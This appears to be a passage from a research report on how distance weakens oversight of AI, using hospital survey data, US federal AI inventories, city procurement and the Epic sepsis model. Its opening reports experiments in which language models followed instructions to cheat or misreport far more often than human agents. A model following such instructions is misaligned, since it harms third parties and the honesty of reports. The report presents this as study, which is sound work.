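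The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them part of a bonus. The language models carried out about 95 percent of such instructions in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task. An institution that automates a caseworker's job may lose someone who would have refused an improper instruction. This is close to Schmitz and Bryson's worry about replacing a varied staff with similar systems.

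The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released by the end of 2024, so these rates do not describe current systems. Of the safeguards tested, an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the principal's own message worked best. General reminders about honesty in the system prompt (the standing instructions a deploying organization can write) worked less well. An authorizer can set a system prompt once for everybody, but would find it much harder to add a specific ban to every request an operator makes.

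In a supplementary study, principals chose an agent after seeing a series of its past reports of die rolls, much as a buyer might choose a product on its track record. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A buyer with good performance data could therefore use it to select a harmful system on purpose. However, these principals were choosing for their own benefit. None of these experiments had a manager select an AI system for employees to use, so they don't show whether such a manager would test it less carefully than someone who had to work with it.

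Delegating to machines can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a game in which group members risk losing their money unless their joint contributions reach a target. Groups cooperated more, and reached the target more often, when participants delegated their contributions to artificial agents. One possible reason is that an agent with a fixed strategy does not change course partway through. The players in this game also shared in any loss, while in the tax task the cost of cheating fell on the Red Cross. This fits the idea that distance from consequences matters more than delegation itself, but the two games differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

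### Operators who have to answer for their decisions

If the authorizer is far away, an institution might rely on operators to catch the system's mistakes. Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking, suggest that operators often miss them. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simulated flight task with 80 students. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers warned them that the aid was fallible but that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

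The aid was still worth having, since students who used it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An authorizer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss the new kind of error that came with this improvement.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then tested whether students would check more if they had to justify their performance. Students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for speed or for the separate tracking task. A hospital that holds nurses accountable for how quickly they respond to alerts might therefore get faster responses without more checking.

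Later evidence is mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports on 52 students who had to tell friend from foe in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable. However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This finding comes only from comparing pilots afterward, so it may reflect the kind of pilot who feels accountable, and it doesn't show that an institution can create the feeling by announcing a rule. Professionals may also have had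 less room to improve than students, because they already had to answer for their decisions at work.

A supervisor's presence might account for some of the effect in students. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, pointed out that earlier studies had a researcher in the room acting as an authority. Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview afterward. Even without an authority figure present, the two groups differed in how much they shared and in their scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, so it isn't clear that accountability changed their behavior. Wilkins also noted that nobody knew how long such effects last, since most of the experiments were short. That may limit how well the findings apply to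 someone like a nurse, who works with a risk score for years.

The flight task also gave students instruments that never failed, so those who felt accountable could check the gauge and find the right answer. Many workplaces lack such instruments. A nurse who feels accountable for patients missed by a sepsis score has no reliable gauge to check, and holding that nurse responsible anyway would create a moral crumple zone.

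### Shorter trips from headquarters

The experiments so far provide little evidence about what happens when decision-makers in a real organization can more easily reach the people and equipment they oversee. Randomly moving company headquarters is impractical, but new airline routes offer a comparable test because they can shorten the trip between a headquarters and a plant without either moving. *Proximity and Investment* (Giroud, 2013) used such routes to estimate how travel time affects companies' plants. After a new route shortened the trip, investment in the plant rose by 8 to 9 percent, and its total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labor, equipment and materials) rose by 1.3 to 1.4 percent.

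Giroud's results held after controlling for local and company-level shocks, which was necessary because airlines might open routes to places that are already booming, or a growing company might persuade them to. The results also held for only those routes that opened because two airlines had merged or an airline had opened a new hub, which have little to do with any one plant. They were stronger for companies whose headquarters staff had less time, as one would expect if the benefit came from easier monitoring. This pattern recalls Aghion and Tirole's overloaded boss. The results were also stronger in the earlier years of the sample, possibly because better communications later made visits less important.

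This is the best causal evidence here that being closer changes what decision-makers do in a real organization, with far more than a few cents at stake. It mostly concerns informational distance, because a new flight does not remove a management level or change a contract. It does not measure testing, complaints or the correction of errors, and higher plant productivity does not necessarily mean better supervision.

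Headquarters also owned the plants, so it bore most of the losses when they were run badly. In the inequality from the previous section, this means that s is high and better information is worth acting on. A minister who could visit a benefits office more easily would also learn more, but might have less reason to respond, because a benefit wrongly refused can appear in the agency's accounts as a saving.

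## Surveys and official records: where oversight is present and where it is missing

Since 2023, the American Hospital Association has asked US hospitals whether they use predictive AI, who developed it and how much of it they have tested on their own data. US federal agencies also list their AI systems in a public inventory. Both sources include organizations where nothing has gone wrong, so they avoid the selection bias of studying only scandals. Neither measures distance directly, but both record who built a system, which is a rough guide to contractual distance. The hospital data also show which hospitals belong to a larger group, where decisions may come from a head office.

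### What hospitals report about testing

The association sends its survey to each hospital's chief executive and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer, fill it in. Among nonfederal acute care hospitals, 58 percent replied in 2023 and 51 percent in 2024, according to a September 2025 data brief from ONC, the federal health department's office for health information technology. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that the hospitals that did not reply tended to be smaller, more rural and less often part of a group. Researchers compensate by giving more weight to replies from hospitals like these. The weights can't correct for differences nobody measured, and a hospital with no one in charge of AI may be especially likely to leave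 the survey unanswered.

Predictive AI here means machine learning or older statistical models that classify people or give them a risk score, like the sepsis software in the earlier example. Respondents reported what share of their models had been evaluated for accuracy and for bias using data from "your hospital or health system". In 2024 they also reported what share had been evaluated or monitored after launch. They could answer all, most, some, few, none or don't know.

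Two analyses of the 2023 answers seem to disagree. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent evaluated them locally for accuracy and 44 percent for bias (Fierce Healthcare, *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*). ONC's brief gives 80 percent for accuracy and 73 percent for bias.

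Both analyses appear to cover the same hospitals, since MedTech Dive reports 1,696 model users in Nong's study, the same number as ONC. The rates almost certainly differ because ONC's headline figures include hospitals that evaluated only a few of their models. When ONC counts only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, its 2023 rates fall to 63 percent for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. Huang and colleagues used the same cutoff and got 62.6 and 45 percent.

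The researchers' wording also suggests this. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) quotes Nong's team as writing that fewer than half of hospitals "systematically evaluated" their models for bias. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) describes the 2023 finding as the share of hospitals that evaluated "consistently", and Everson and Nong both worked on the original study. The remaining two-point difference in accuracy might come from how each team treated blank answers.

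The strict cutoff, which counts only hospitals that check all or most of their models, is the better measure of oversight. A hospital that has tested three of its 20 models counts as an evaluator in ONC's headline rate, even though the other 17 may be in use on its wards. By the strict measure, the share of hospitals testing their models rose in 2024 to 71 percent for accuracy and 57 percent for bias, and 58 percent monitored their models after launch. Everson and colleagues got somewhat lower figures from the same 2024 survey (66 percent for accuracy, 53 percent for bias and 53 percent for monitoring), probably because they also counted hospitals whose models run outside the electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. They found that 47 percent of hospitals did all three kinds of checking for most or all of their models, and 33 percent did none of the three at that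 level.

In 2024, 82 percent of hospitals reported evaluating at least a few models for accuracy and 15 percent answered "don't know", which leaves about 3 percent for "none". For bias, 21 percent answered "don't know". The respondents were supposed to be the best-informed people in their hospitals, so these answers suggest a good deal of informational distance, although some may have chosen "don't know" because "none" was embarrassing.

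Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals that didn't know who had developed their models rose from 1.0 percent in 2023 to 16.8 percent in 2024. A change in the survey form may account for part of the increase. In 2023, respondents who didn't know whether their hospital used predictive models skipped the questions that followed, and the 2024 form had a different layout.

The hospitals reported all of these figures themselves. A chief information officer who chose a model and is responsible for evaluating it has an obvious reason to report that the evaluation took place. The association does not collect dates or test results, so outsiders cannot verify a positive answer from the survey data.

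### Builders test more, and so do hospital groups

Nong and colleagues found that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had developed some of their own models, at hospitals with high operating margins and at members of multi-hospital groups. The theory of contractual distance predicts the difference between builders and buyers. ONC's figures show that group members also test much more than independent hospitals, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of organizational distance predicts. Under that theory, each extra layer weakens oversight, and joining a group puts a head office above the hospital's own managers.

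| Hospitals | Used predictive AI, 2024 | Users with self-developed models, 2023 → 2024 | Users that tested all or most models for accuracy, 2023 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 30% → 23% | 44% → 41% |
| Members of a group | 86% | 58% → 55% | 66% → 76% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 49% → 46% | 61% → 65% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 54% → 53% | 65% → 74% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 26% → 35% | 55% → 53% |
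| Nonprofit | 80% | 53% → 54% | 60% → 72% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% → 43% | 85% → 83% |
| Customers of the leading health record vendor | 90% | 50% → 56% | 69% → 80% |
| Customers of other vendors | 50% | 59% → 38% | 53% → 52% |

In a year, the gap between hospitals that belong to a group and independent hospitals grew from 22 points to 35 in accuracy testing and from 16 points to 31 in bias testing. The number of beds probably explains little of this, since the largest hospitals were only 9 points ahead of the smallest in 2024.

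Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question. An independent hospital can truthfully report an evaluation only if someone tested the model on that hospital's patients. A member of a 20-hospital group can report one even if the group tested the model only at its main hospital in another city, because the question covers data from "your hospital or health system". The member hospital would then have no local evaluation to show whether the model performs worse there.

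Group membership is also a crude measure of organizational distance. Respondents did not report who had approved each model, and a hospital in a group may choose its own software, while the executives of a large independent hospital rarely see a ward. Even so, the results fit the simple theory poorly. They fit better with the idea that a larger organization can spread the cost of tests and specialists over many sites.

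These evaluation rates leave out hospitals that use no predictive AI, which include most independent hospitals. Multiplying the share of hospitals that use it by the share of users that do not report testing most of their models gives a rough rate of mostly untested use among all hospitals. The result is 21 percent for group members (0.86 × 0.24) and 22 percent for independent hospitals (0.37 × 0.59). A patient at a randomly chosen hospital is therefore about as likely to encounter mostly untested models in either kind. An independent hospital that declines to buy a model because it cannot test it is arguably overseeing AI rather well, but the evaluation rates do not count it.

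More than two thirds of hospitals belong to groups, and the share with mostly untested models is nearly equal among group and independent hospitals. Group hospitals would therefore make up about two thirds of the hospitals with mostly untested models, and a collection of scandals would probably feature mainly group hospitals.

### Skill, money and the meaning of "self-developed"

The hospital characteristics associated with more testing also tend to occur together. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed the association's 2025 survey. Among hospitals using predictive AI, those in groups were 43 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to have developed some of their own models, after adjustment for size, ownership and other characteristics. Hospitals in the top fifth for operating margin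 were 15 points more likely to have done so than the rest. Hospitals that build models therefore tend to be richer and to belong to groups, so a simple comparison with hospitals that buy models partly reflects differences in wealth.

Nong's team suggested that building a model and testing one take similar technical expertise, an explanation that has little to do with distance. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, the team also suggested possible reasons some hospitals don't evaluate: cost, too little technical capacity, underestimating the potential harm, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it. Only the missing financial incentive clearly resembles one of the four kinds of distance, distance from consequences.

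Changes between the two years provide a crude check on whether building models causes hospitals to test them. If it does, testing should fall where hospitals stop building. Among for-profit hospitals, the share with self-developed models fell from 83 to 43 percent in a year, but the share that tested most of their models for accuracy fell only from 85 to 83 percent. Customers of the smaller health record vendors show a similar pattern. Government-owned hospitals built more and tested slightly less. This fits the explanation based on expertise, since data scientists can still test models after their hospital switches to buying them.

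This evidence is weak, though, because somewhat different hospitals answered each year and one head office may answer for many hospitals. For-profit hospitals reported identical rates for accuracy and bias in both years, 85 percent in 2023 and 83 percent in 2024. That looks more like a few companies giving one answer for all their sites than hundreds of separate decisions.

The label "self-developed" is also imprecise. Richwine and colleagues think it usually means a hospital has modified a commercial product, for example by writing prompts for it. Many hospitals that build models also buy them. In Nong's data, 26 percent of hospitals used models from their health record vendor, other companies and their own staff, while 24 percent relied only on their health record vendor.

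Respondents gave one answer about testing for all their models together, so the survey doesn't show whether builders test only the models they built. If they test purchased models just as thoroughly, skill is the likelier explanation for the difference, but if they trust vendors' figures for those models, contractual distance is likelier.

The choice of vendor may matter as well. In 2024, 80 percent of hospitals using the leading vendor, which Richwine and colleagues identify as Epic, tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52 percent of hospitals using other vendors. Both groups buy their record software, so whether a hospital buys or builds cannot explain the gap. Some vendors may make testing easier for their customers, or richer hospitals may be more likely to choose Epic.

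Hospitals also seem to test models less when the people affected are not inpatients. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals using models for outpatient follow-up or billing did less local evaluation than those using them to predict risks for inpatients. They suggested that hospitals may wrongly see administrative tools as low-risk. Billing was the fastest-growing use in ONC's data, rising from 36 to 61 percent of hospitals with predictive AI between 2023 and 2024. Billing errors affect patients who have already gone home, so the difference in evaluation is one of the few results in the survey that bear on distance from consequences. But the same pattern would appear if hospitals judged, correctly or not, that a wrong bill does less harm than a missed infection.

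Newer data show hospitals moving toward purchased tools. In the 2025 survey, 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI, mostly to write up notes from recordings of appointments. Of these, 85 percent had tools from outside developers other than their health record vendor, and only 29 percent had developed any themselves, compared with 55 percent of hospitals using predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals had tested their generative tools. Everson and colleagues' earlier findings give some reason for concern. Of the hospitals that did not consistently evaluate their predictive AI in any of the three ways, 28 percent already used generative AI in 2024. The American Hospital Association's latest survey again includes questions on AI (American Hospital Association, 2026).

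### When several bodies are accountable

In 2024, 74 percent of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive models. Two thirds named a committee or task force for predictive AI, and 60 percent named department leaders. Fifty-six percent named another committee, such as one for clinical decision support, 55 percent named a senior executive, and 41 percent named IT staff. Thirteen percent of hospitals named all five, and 3 percent named none.

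ONC likens this arrangement to the "three lines of defense" in finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the models. Thompson's problem of many hands gives a reason to expect less checking when more bodies are accountable, because each may assume that another has done the work. The survey data could be used to test these predictions by comparing evaluation rates at hospitals with one accountable body and hospitals with four, but ONC's brief does not do this. The comparison would have to account for large groups probably having both more committees and more data scientists.

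The question also covers only who is accountable for evaluating a model, so a hospital could name all five bodies and still have nobody who can withdraw one that fails.

### Federal agencies classify their own systems

Unlike hospitals, which can ignore a survey, US federal agencies have to report their AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, publishes an inventory of these uses with the agencies' answers to a questionnaire about each one. The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025.

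*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) traces individual systems through three releases. The inventories have no permanent identification numbers, and agencies often rename their systems, so the researchers had to reconstruct the links. They first matched entries with identical identifiers or titles, or where one title began with the whole of the other. For the rest, they scored every possible pair on the similarity of titles, descriptions and bureaus, and an algorithm proposed the best match for each entry. One researcher then reviewed the likeliest pairs by hand. For example, "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" were the same system, but the "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and the "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" were not. The method produced 1,332 pairs between 2024 and 2025, though it could still miss systems that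 an agency had merged, split or heavily renamed.

In 2024, 272 of the matched systems had a "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" label. OMB replaced both labels with a single high-impact category in 2025. Agencies classified 228 of the 272 as high-impact but not the other 44, about one in six. They put 16 of the 44 in a category called "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written justification. They classified the other 28 as "not high-impact", which requires no justification, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

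Agencies have to answer the inventory's questions about testing, monitoring, operator training and appeals only for deployed systems labeled high-impact. The requirement to stop using a system that fails the government's minimum risk practices also applies only to high-impact systems.

The written justifications contained little information. Agencies supplied 109 of them across the 2025 inventory but used only 69 different texts. The Department of Justice used the same sentence, which restated the official definition, for all 32 of its entries. The department's Office of Justice Programs classified PATTERN, a tool that scores a person's risk of reoffending, as high-impact, but its Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

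An agency that wants to keep using a system therefore decides for itself whether that system falls under the strictest rules. This gives the agency a motive to choose a less strict category, but it doesn't prove that any agency did so for that reason. Some of the 44 systems may never have belonged in the stricter categories. Agencies may also still monitor systems that they no longer have to report on, but the public has lost the information those reports provided.

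### Operator training and the limits of official records

Das and colleagues found that agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1 percent of high-impact systems. This figure understates how much training exists, because the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) left the question blank for all of its systems and the Department of Justice described all of its training as in progress. VA had at least 94 of the roughly 227 deployed high-impact entries, and without them the share with established training would be at least 31 percent. After a deadline in April 2026, VA completed its risk-management answers for most of its systems and moved the others to categories that did not require answers. Even where training existed, agencies did not report what operators had learned about interpreting or overriding the system's output.

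Much of the apparent change in the inventories likewise comes from how particular agencies fill in the form. Between 2024 and 2025, 110 matched systems gained an answer to the question of whether they needed security approval to operate, and 89 lost one. The Department of Justice accounted for 105 of the gains and VA for 84 of the losses. A researcher who treated blank answers as a sign of weak oversight would mostly be measuring these two departments' reporting habits.

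Some changes in individual entries are more informative. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a system called Hurricane Score in case management and conceded that an inaccurate score might make a person's requirements stricter or more lenient. In 2024, the department reported that people could contest an outcome through an established fallback and escalation process. In 2025, it reported that the law precluded an appeal but did not explain the change. Someone affected by the score would have had to compare both releases to notice it. The department retired the system in 2026.

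The inventories could in principle show whether agencies oversee purchased systems less well than those they build. For 2025, agencies described 34 percent of systems as developed in-house, 37 percent as developed by contractors or vendors, and 26 percent as a combination. They also reported on monitoring and training for high-impact systems. Das and colleagues report these answers separately and do not compare oversight of purchased and in-house systems.

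VA's blank entries would dominate such a comparison, because so many of the high-impact systems are VA's. The records of who built each system are also inconsistent from year to year. Among 425 matched systems with an answer in both years, the share with some in-house development rose from 60 to 77 percent in one year. Agencies are unlikely to have rebuilt that many systems so quickly, and OMB had reworded the answer options in between.

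Commercial software is the most weakly documented. In 2025, OMB moved off-the-shelf AI into a separate file, where each agency states only whether it uses such products for common tasks like summarizing long reports. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the file contains nothing about how any office uses it, on what data or under whose supervision. Contractual distance is probably greatest for mass-market products like Copilot, because a single office has little power to negotiate terms. This makes them the most important products for testing the theory, but the inventories contain the least information about them.

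### Purchases that skip review

Interviews can explain how a system gets into use with so little documentation. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves. The study recruited interviewees through personal contacts and overrepresents large cities, so it is better evidence of how purchases escape review than of how often they do.

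Cities generally let employees use a government purchasing card to buy anything below a set price. These purchases involve no competitive bidding or negotiated contract, and the city accepts the vendor's standard terms. One procurement director explained that the thresholds are meant to sort purchases by risk, with price as the measure. This works for office furniture but not for AI, because a free tool can handle highly sensitive information. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that lacked a proper way to get consent for data collection, which could have exposed residents' information to the vendor. An IT leader there said his department had little way of seeing such purchases. Another city centrally reviews everything that involves a vendor, including donations, which shows that cities can close this gap.

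In these cases, organizational distance is close to zero because the employee who picks the transcription tool also uses it. But nobody tests or monitors the tool or negotiates a contract for it, and the city's reviewers don't know it exists. The harm falls on the residents whose information leaks. Moving the decision closer to the place of use did not produce oversight here, and it excluded the specialists who might have provided some.

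Reviewers who do hear about a purchase may be unable to stop it. One IT director, whose city required an AI review to approve any purchase, turned down a product when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Reviewers in other cities had no such power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. The hospital committees that can only make recommendations are similarly limited.

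Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already had under contract, and several employees struggled to switch them off. Often nobody was responsible for monitoring performance after launch. One city wanted to monitor a gunshot detection system, but the vendor provided no evaluations or advice on how to do them, so city staff created their own measures. Other employees thought monitoring was the vendor's responsibility. Vendors have little reason to publish unfavorable results, so a city that relies on them to do so may not see those results for a long time.

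Getting the figures doesn't always help either. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for a standard measure of how well their models fit the data, though no one in her department knew what a good value would be. The hospital surveys show the same shortage of skill, which better reporting by vendors would not fix.

GAO found similar gaps in federal purchasing, but it chose the 13 acquisitions it reviewed for variety, so they cannot show how common the gaps are. Its auditors distinguished purchases in which an agency sought to meet a need from those in which a vendor offered AI that nobody had specifically requested, such as the General Services Administration's maintenance chatbot. In the auditors' judgment, vendor-driven purchases can bring new capabilities to an agency sooner, but they carry a greater risk of unexpected costs and of *model drift*, a decline in a model's reliability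 over time, if the contract has no terms about AI. The auditors did not compare failure rates between the two kinds of purchase.

The auditors also found that none of the four agencies whose purchases they examined in depth required staff to record lessons from buying AI. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used a vendor's model to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Its officials noticed that the model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected further errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document what they had observed, and the agency renewed its use of the vendor for another 12 months. Staff elsewhere in the agency who used the same contract might never have learned of the problem. DHS, the agency's parent department, reported in February 2026 that it had retired the system.

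VA stopped one purchased system before it went into full use. The software searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, and in January 2023 officials decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Good oversight was therefore possible despite the distance created by a large bureaucracy and an outside supplier. But the officials recorded no lessons from the decision, even though VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

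## Performance studies and investigations in health care

Hospitals that report testing a purchased model seldom publish the results. The sepsis model from Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of electronic health records, is an exception, because researchers at several of Epic's customers have published how it performed on their own patients. Its history therefore shows how long a weak product can stay in use and who is harmed as a result.

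### The first version of the Epic sepsis model

Epic developed its sepsis prediction model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any regulator or outside group had tested it. Hospitals probably chose it partly because it came with record software they already used. Money may also have been a factor. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* describes a 2021 investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms.

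The best-known independent test came from the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. It counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

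In 1,000 such stays, 66 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them and miss 44, and it would raise false alarms about another 159 patients. The 44 bear the risk of late treatment, although doctors may recognize sepsis in many of them without an alert. The false alarms mainly burden nurses and doctors. A clinician told MedCity News (2021) that one patient with lung disease had set off the warning two or three times a day because he was short of breath and his heart was racing. The clinician thought the warnings were distressing the nurses, who kept wondering whether they were failing the patient.

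A higher threshold would spare staff some false alarms but leave more sepsis cases unflagged. Each health system chooses its own threshold, so whoever sets it decides how much of the burden falls on patients and how much on staff, usually without bearing any of it themselves.

Most of the 22 correct alerts would also have changed little, because about 17 of those patients received timely antibiotics anyway. Across the whole study, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who received antibiotics late or not at all, or one in every 38 patients it flagged.

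Epic cited the same 183 patients in the model's defense. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the model was meant to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss, and that in real use it would probably have found these patients. It also objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before launch and had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients.

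The point about thresholds is fair for the false alarms, but it does not address the study's other main result, which was a common measure of a model's accuracy: the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, and the Michigan researchers found 63 percent. The measure covers every possible threshold, so choosing a different one cannot improve it.

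Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. Singh thought this definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

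A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients supported this explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model looked accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) puts its accuracy at 87 percent with those predictions included, and 53 percent when only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture were counted. The higher figure partly reflected what the hospital's doctors already suspected, so an executive who relied on it would have overestimated what the hospital was paying for.

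Epic said that customers had complete transparency. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* quotes the company as saying that administrators could see the full formula and that accuracy figures were on its customer website. The informational distance therefore did not come from secrecy between vendor and buyer. But the nurse answering an alert was unlikely to consult that website, and a hospital could not have learned from it how the model performed on its own wards.

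The sepsis model's performance varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for nine hospitals, ranging from 54 to 72 percent on the ranking measure. The model did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. Its performance could also change quickly at a single site. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, daily alerts across 24 hospitals rose by 43 percent while the number of patients fell by 35 percent, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Alerts per patient more than doubled, partly because the remaining patients were sicker. A hospital that had tested the model only once, in 2019, would not have known from that test how many alerts its nurses were receiving by April 2020.

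### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but the first large independent evaluation at several health systems appeared only in February 2026. That study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model before launch.

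In a smaller evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version that Epic delivers without retraining. They ran it on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system. The table converts the published rates into counts per 1,000 hospital encounters, with false alarms for the second version rounded to the nearest ten.

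| Version and health system | Patients with sepsis | Flagged | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 |
| Second version, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 160 |
| Second version, Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Second version, Emory | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| Second version, MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |
| Second version without retraining, Tufts | 33 | 20 | 13 | 120 |

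The first row is not directly comparable with the others, because the definitions of sepsis differ and Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of their sites to catch 60 percent of cases. They also ran both versions on the same patients, which is a fairer test and shows that Epic had fixed a real fault. With each version set to catch 60 percent of cases, 7 to 14 percent of the patients flagged by the old version had sepsis, compared with 13 to 26 percent for the new one. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted.

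A purchaser could easily overlook the limits of this improvement. The new version cannot reliably score patients in their first hour unless a blood count is available, so the evaluation excluded patients who became septic before then. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60 percent to about 42 percent.

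The threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, on a scale from 0 to 100. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get far more false alarms or miss far more cases than it expected.

Counting patients also understates how many false alarms a nurse sees, because the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes and can raise repeated alerts about the same one. At Tufts there were six false alarms for every correct one when the researchers counted each patient once, and 24 when they assessed predictions hour by hour. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for some hours. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the model ranked patients hardly better than chance, because early false alarms had silenced later alerts about people who did develop sepsis. A manager who silences repeat alerts to help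 nurses might therefore transfer risk back to patients, and would need local data to find out.

A sepsis model's measured performance depends on which definition of sepsis is chosen. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version in the background at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, before deciding whether to show its scores to clinicians. Under three standard definitions, sepsis occurred in 1.2, 2.0 and 2.9 percent of encounters, and the model's ranking accuracy was 94, 85 and 89 percent, respectively. A contractual guarantee to detect a given share of sepsis cases would therefore mean little unless the contract also specified the definition. This is an example of the incomplete contracts that Hart and colleagues described.

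To retrain the model, Mass General Brigham matched the model's inputs to its own records and used about 250,000 past encounters as training data. A small hospital may have neither the data nor the staff to do this, so a remedy that depends on retraining favors the buyers who were already best equipped to notice the original fault.

Epic released the new version about 17 months after the Michigan study. More than 100 organizations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the study, Epic told Wong and colleagues. Some of them may have tuned it carefully or set it to run without interrupting anyone. Hospitals could have stopped the model at any time, and STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that some had already turned the alerts off.

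Some purchased models perform about as well as their vendor reports. Patel and colleagues searched for every published outside test of Epic's predictive tools and found 22 studies. The sepsis model's first version averaged 65 percent on the ranking measure, well below Epic's range. A tool that predicts death within the coming months or years averaged 76 percent, compared with Epic's 89. But Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care, averaged 79 percent, close to Epic's 80. All these tools came from the same vendor, so contractual distance alone cannot explain why some fell short and another did not. Buyers needed local tests to find out which tools matched Epic's figures.

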